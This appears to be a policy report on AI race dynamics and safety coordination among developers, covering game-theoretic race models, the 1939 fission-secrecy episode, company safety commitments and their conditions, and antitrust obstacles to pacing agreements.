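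In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much safety a leading team can choose without losing its lead. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

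When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's level of safety comes out as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, its rival would prefer to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses:

- a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.25
- a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5
- a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1

The chance of disaster is therefore 20% between fairly friendly rivals and 80% between bitter ones, with the same technology and the same lead.

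More surprisingly, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger tends to rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that discovers a rival just behind it cuts its precautions. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it had released figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help the industry agree on common thresholds. The figures also show competitors how far behind or ahead they are, which is a reason for some unease. Releasing them could still do more good than harm if the industry agrees on thresholds, since the teams in the 2016 model can't make agreements. Developers could, however, use much more information about rivals' safeguards.

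### The neutron papers of 1939

On the eve of the Second World War, physicists tried to agree to hold back a dangerous discovery (Spencer Weart, *Scientists with a Secret*, 1976). They had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one.

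On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was among the few that could measure the neutrons. He said that he and his colleagues were thinking of keeping such results out of print, and that he would cable if they decided to. No cable came, and after Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the neutrons, *Nature* published their paper on 18 March.

The Americans made a proper proposal only on 31 March, when Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on the group's behalf. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, to preserve credit for their discoveries, but would ask the journals to delay printing them. American authors had already done this with their own neutron papers, and colleagues in Britain were willing to help. The French answered that the idea was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related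 work. They published a second paper on 22 April, estimating that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. After the French refused, the Americans published too. Within days, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about uranium.

Joliot-Curie was a defector only in the game theorist's sense, because he did not break a promise. He had received one letter about a plan that its supporters hadn't settled, and was asked to join only after his main result was in print. He also had reason to think that the Americans weren't keeping quiet. He gained credit by publishing, but he also believed in open science, and he was right that information had already started to leak.

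The case supports the view that restraint fails if one capable group does not take part, and that organisers need to approach every such group before the race is nearly over. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when an American committee arranged for journals to hold back papers on fission. Working through the journals gave the committee a control over publication that Szilard had not had through his letters. Websites that host model weights could similarly control releases today, although people can share the files without them, as they did with LLaMA.

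The Joliot-Curie case is weaker evidence about how much harm a release does. Germany never built a bomb, and the French paper also alerted scientists in Britain. Several laboratories could have repeated the measurement within weeks, so Joliot-Curie's second paper probably made the knowledge available only slightly sooner. He also published a number, which was still years of work away from a bomb, whereas a group that publishes weights releases a finished tool. Stopping publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

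### What could bind a developer that never agreed

The most promising argument for binding outsiders is fairness. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people limit their own freedom under a common scheme, anyone who benefits from it owes them the same restraint. If most developers keep strong hacking tools private and this makes the internet safer, a small team that works online benefits too.

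Robert Nozick attacked this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a loudspeaker and take turns entertaining the street for a day each. You have enjoyed listening, and now it is your turn. Nozick denied that you owe them a day, since you never asked for the entertainment and couldn't avoid hearing it. By the same reasoning, developers can't create an obligation just by doing something that helps everybody.

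Nozick's reply is convincing about the neighbour who only listens, but less so about someone who seeks out the benefit and exploits it. A company that publishes a dangerous model because its rivals are holding theirs back, leaving the market empty, is exploiting their restraint. If any outsider deserves to be called a defector, this company does. In the first table, it gets 4 only because the other laboratory accepted 0.

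Even then, the scheme has to be fair, and outsiders need some say in it. The Chinese developers whom Amodei most wants to restrain had no part in drafting his plan, which also tries to preserve America's lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The Chinese government has its own ambitions in AI, but the complaint has some force, since developers who are behind have no duty to stay there just because those ahead have agreed that it would be safer.

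OpenAI has been somewhat more open to including others. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards and thinks discussions of them should cover both open and closed models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast their models improve each year. It would have left alone companies and open-source projects whose models fell below a high capability threshold. That is a sensible way to treat groups that have no say in the agreement, provided their models really are weak.

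Reciprocity means that those who ask for restraint practise it themselves. Leahy withheld his GPT-2 replica partly to signal that he would cooperate, and such a signal is worth sending only if others cooperate in return. A developer that publishes whatever suits its business has little ground to complain when a smaller group does the same.

Outsiders also need to be able to check whether developers are keeping the norm. The New Indian Express column recalls that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A limit on how fast a company improves its models has the same problem, since a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one using an existing model to answer questions. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this. Publishing weights is much easier to police, because nobody can do it in secret.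 A norm against releasing certain models is therefore more realistic than a norm about the pace of training, though outsiders would still need to see test results to know which models it covered.

An outsider who isn't bound by any norm may still do wrong by releasing a dangerous model. The people it would harm have a claim against whoever publishes it, regardless of what AI companies have agreed among themselves. Having signed no agreement is a complete defense against a rival's charge of betrayal, but not against the complaint of a hospital whose network went down because of the release.

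### The promises that companies have made

| Commitment | What the company promised or proposed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | To stop competing with a careful project that is close to success, and help it | OpenAI judging the project careful and close enough |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Strong safeguards on high-risk models | May change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
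| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | To pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic having a significant lead |
| Anthropic's announcement, 30 November 2026 | At least six weeks' delay in training its next model | Nothing that rivals do |
| OpenAI's statement, 30 November 2026 | Shared limits on how capable AI may become | Standards that don't exist yet |

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusual because a rival's progress would make OpenAI more cooperative. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough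 to qualify, and it could delay that decision for a long time.

The promise also fits poorly with the company's more recent statements. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* found a definite change in the principles Altman published in April 2026. In its November statement, OpenAI favours "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" and expects developers to keep competing. A company that believes this could still step aside for a rival near the end, but it seems a good deal less likely to do so.

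#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks people face have actually changed;
2. say publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
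4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the clause. Z.ai published a model that could sometimes build complete attacks on a browser, and simple tricks could get past its refusals. OpenAI could have argued that the first condition was met for hacking of that kind. The third condition would have been much harder to meet for GPT-6 Astra, because Astra was far better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and Z.ai's release did nothing to make Astra less dangerous without safeguards. The fourth would have been easy to meet, since almost any working safeguard is more protective than Z.ai's.

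It isn't clear whether the clause is still in force. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document that contains it. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new system under which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. That overview does not mention adjusting to rivals, but the omission doesn't show that the clause has been dropped. OpenAI should say whether it still applies, because other companies may be basing their own policies on it.

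#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't make its models safe enough. By October 2024, the policy allowed some loosening if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

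Taken literally, that condition leaves little of the promise. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from 30 November, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause. The company announced the change openly, so it revised its promise rather than secretly breaking it. But anyone who had held back because Anthropic had promised to pause was entitled to reconsider.

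#### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic then did more than its weakened policy seems to require. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again rejected a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he postponed the main training of Anthropic's next model from November to January without requiring anything of rivals in return, and said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. Lotz, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models.

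According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had also held back some new models from general release and is moving technical staff to safety and security. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

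OpenAI's statement a few hours later mostly called for collective action. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise over time, and asked for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed way to measure any of this. However, OpenAI had already acted alone in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

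Both companies have reasons to stress how much they lose through restraint, since a sacrifice makes them look better and strengthens their case for binding everyone else. The evidence on how much they lose is mixed. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, and one day's trading can't show which customers Anthropic will lose next spring. Still, investors don't seem to have thought that a company gains nothing by holding back alone. If they are right, some of these companies may be in a stag hunt and could exercise more restraint than they tend to claim.

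### When conditions are prudent and when they excuse everyone

A conditional commitment is a safety promise that lapses or weakens if competitors don't match it. The obvious argument for one is that a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may lose its influence without preventing much harm. Stating the condition openly is also more honest than making an absolute promise and dropping it under pressure.

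There is a better argument, which comes from playing the same game repeatedly. Suppose that A and B face the prisoner's dilemma with every new model, and that after each round there is a probability d that another will follow. Each promises to hold back until the other releases, and after that to release every time. Keeping the promise is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

and cheating is worth 4 once and 1 in every later round:

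4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if d is one third or more. So the threat to stop cooperating can sustain cooperation, which trust could not do in a single round. An unconditional promise would remove the threat, and B could then release every time and collect 4.

This works only if each laboratory can see what the other does. If A needs two rounds to notice that B has cheated, B collects 4 twice, and the minimum value of d rises from 0.33 to about 0.58. There must also be later rounds in which to respond. A release that causes a catastrophe, or gives one laboratory a lead that nobody can close, ends the game, so the threat of later retaliation cannot deter it.

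Mistakes are a serious problem too. Suppose that each of two laboratories reviews the other's safeguards every three months and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they have slipped. Over three years they make 24 such judgements, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

If a false alarm leads one laboratory to loosen its safeguards, the other has a real reason to loosen its own. With five laboratories each making one such judgement per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 95%. These errors don't require bad faith, and each company also has a financial reason to interpret doubtful evidence as permitting a release. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod found that successful strategies in games like this retaliate but also forgive, so that one bad round doesn't spoil all the later ones. Neither OpenAI's clause nor reports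 of Anthropic's February policy describe a way to return to the stricter standard.

The worst feature of such conditions is that they can tie everyone's standards to those of the least careful company. If every developer promises only to do better than the worst one, a single reckless release weakens all the promises at once, and each company can truthfully say that it was responding to someone else. DeepSeek's release policy carries the same risk, because its tiers move with competitors' models. Altman himself rejected this kind of excuse in September. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

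A condition is easier to defend if it names a specific event, if someone outside the company confirms that event, and if the response is no larger than necessary. There should also be a minimum standard that holds whatever rivals do. OpenAI's requirement not to add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm comes close, but the company itself judges whether it has met that requirement. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, a competitor's carelessness seems to be a reason only for more caution.

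Making a promise conditional on rivals' behaviour makes more sense for some acts than for others. A company that resumes training because a rival wouldn't stop can pause again later. If it publishes dangerous weights for the same reason, it can't return to cooperating, even if the rival's bad behaviour turns out to have been a mistake or a rumour. A conditional promise not to release weights should therefore require much stronger evidence of a rival's defection before it lapses than a promise about the pace of development.

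### Antitrust law and the safe harbour

Companies could avoid much of this guesswork by making agreements with one another, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could see a joint promise to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The firm sells advice on such problems, but the warning is well founded.

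Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such arguments. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies, which had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, settled the case.

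Each company is still free to hold back on its own, publish its standards and hope that others follow. American courts also protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Publicly offering to hold back if a named rival does the same is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, charged the advertising company Valassis over a call with investors in which it had in effect offered its rival a truce on prices. Nobody knows how the commission would treat a similar offer about safety.

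Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of certain joint ventures against their harm to competition, and companies that register a venture face smaller damages if they lose. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement and thinks Congress may need to create a safe harbour, a rule that shields specified conduct from lawsuits. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that Amodei asked for a waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman said that companies needn't wait for a waiver before doing more on safety. This is true of most of the measures in this report, such as proper model testing, which a company can do without a competitor's consent.

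The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories using a safe harbour to cooperate on safety and against distillation should, in return, have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute, a free-market think tank, wants American models to displace Chinese ones and thinks a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

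The trade is attractive because the public would get something in return for letting powerful companies cooperate, and older models would become available to researchers and defenders without anyone having to defect. But a release schedule puts pressure on evaluators, because a company that fails the evaluation would risk losing its legal protection. The trade would be safe only if a company could keep that protection after evaluators found its model too dangerous to release. The protection should also cover only the discussions that safety requires, so that companies don't use it to discuss prices.

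### Whether such norms protect the leading companies

Critics of Amodei's plan think it is a way of keeping competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would crush young companies, while established ones could easily afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that Open Philanthropy, a funder of the evaluator METR, was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. None of this shows that an evaluation was dishonest, but a small developer required to use these evaluators could reasonably ask for others.

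Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a company that voluntarily accepts a costly rule gains an advantage if the state then forces the rule on competitors who find it harder to bear. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on its own and asked governments to require them of other frontier companies, which fits this pattern.

Asking for regulation is also consistent with being an honest company in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for releasing a dangerous model would make holding back the better choice whatever the other laboratory did. Both would then get 3 instead of 1, which neither could achieve alone. A company that sincerely wanted to hold back would ask for such a penalty, so we can infer little about its motives from the request.

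InfoQ, a Chinese technology outlet, quotes a complaint by David Sacks about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. He says it defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, although today's leading models use about 10²⁷ and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. He adds that the bill also counted later training, so a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model of that size might need independent audits and embedded evaluators. Sacks has long opposed Anthropic's policies, but anyone with the text could check this objection. He was attacking a passage in Amodei's November essay which states that the company supports only rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier developers. If Sacks has described the draft correctly, it didn't match that aim.

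UA.News reports that the draft leaked in October and that one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. It also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who answers the critics by saying that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. His point is somewhat reassuring, but the public debate about this bill began only because someone leaked the draft.

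A threshold based on computing power, like those in existing frontier laws, is also a poor guide to how dangerous a small group's model is. For the ten-person team to accept a norm as fair, it would have to depend on what the team's model can do in tests and let the team publish a weak model without paying for an auditor. It would also have to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI on the same terms, with evaluators neither company had chosen.
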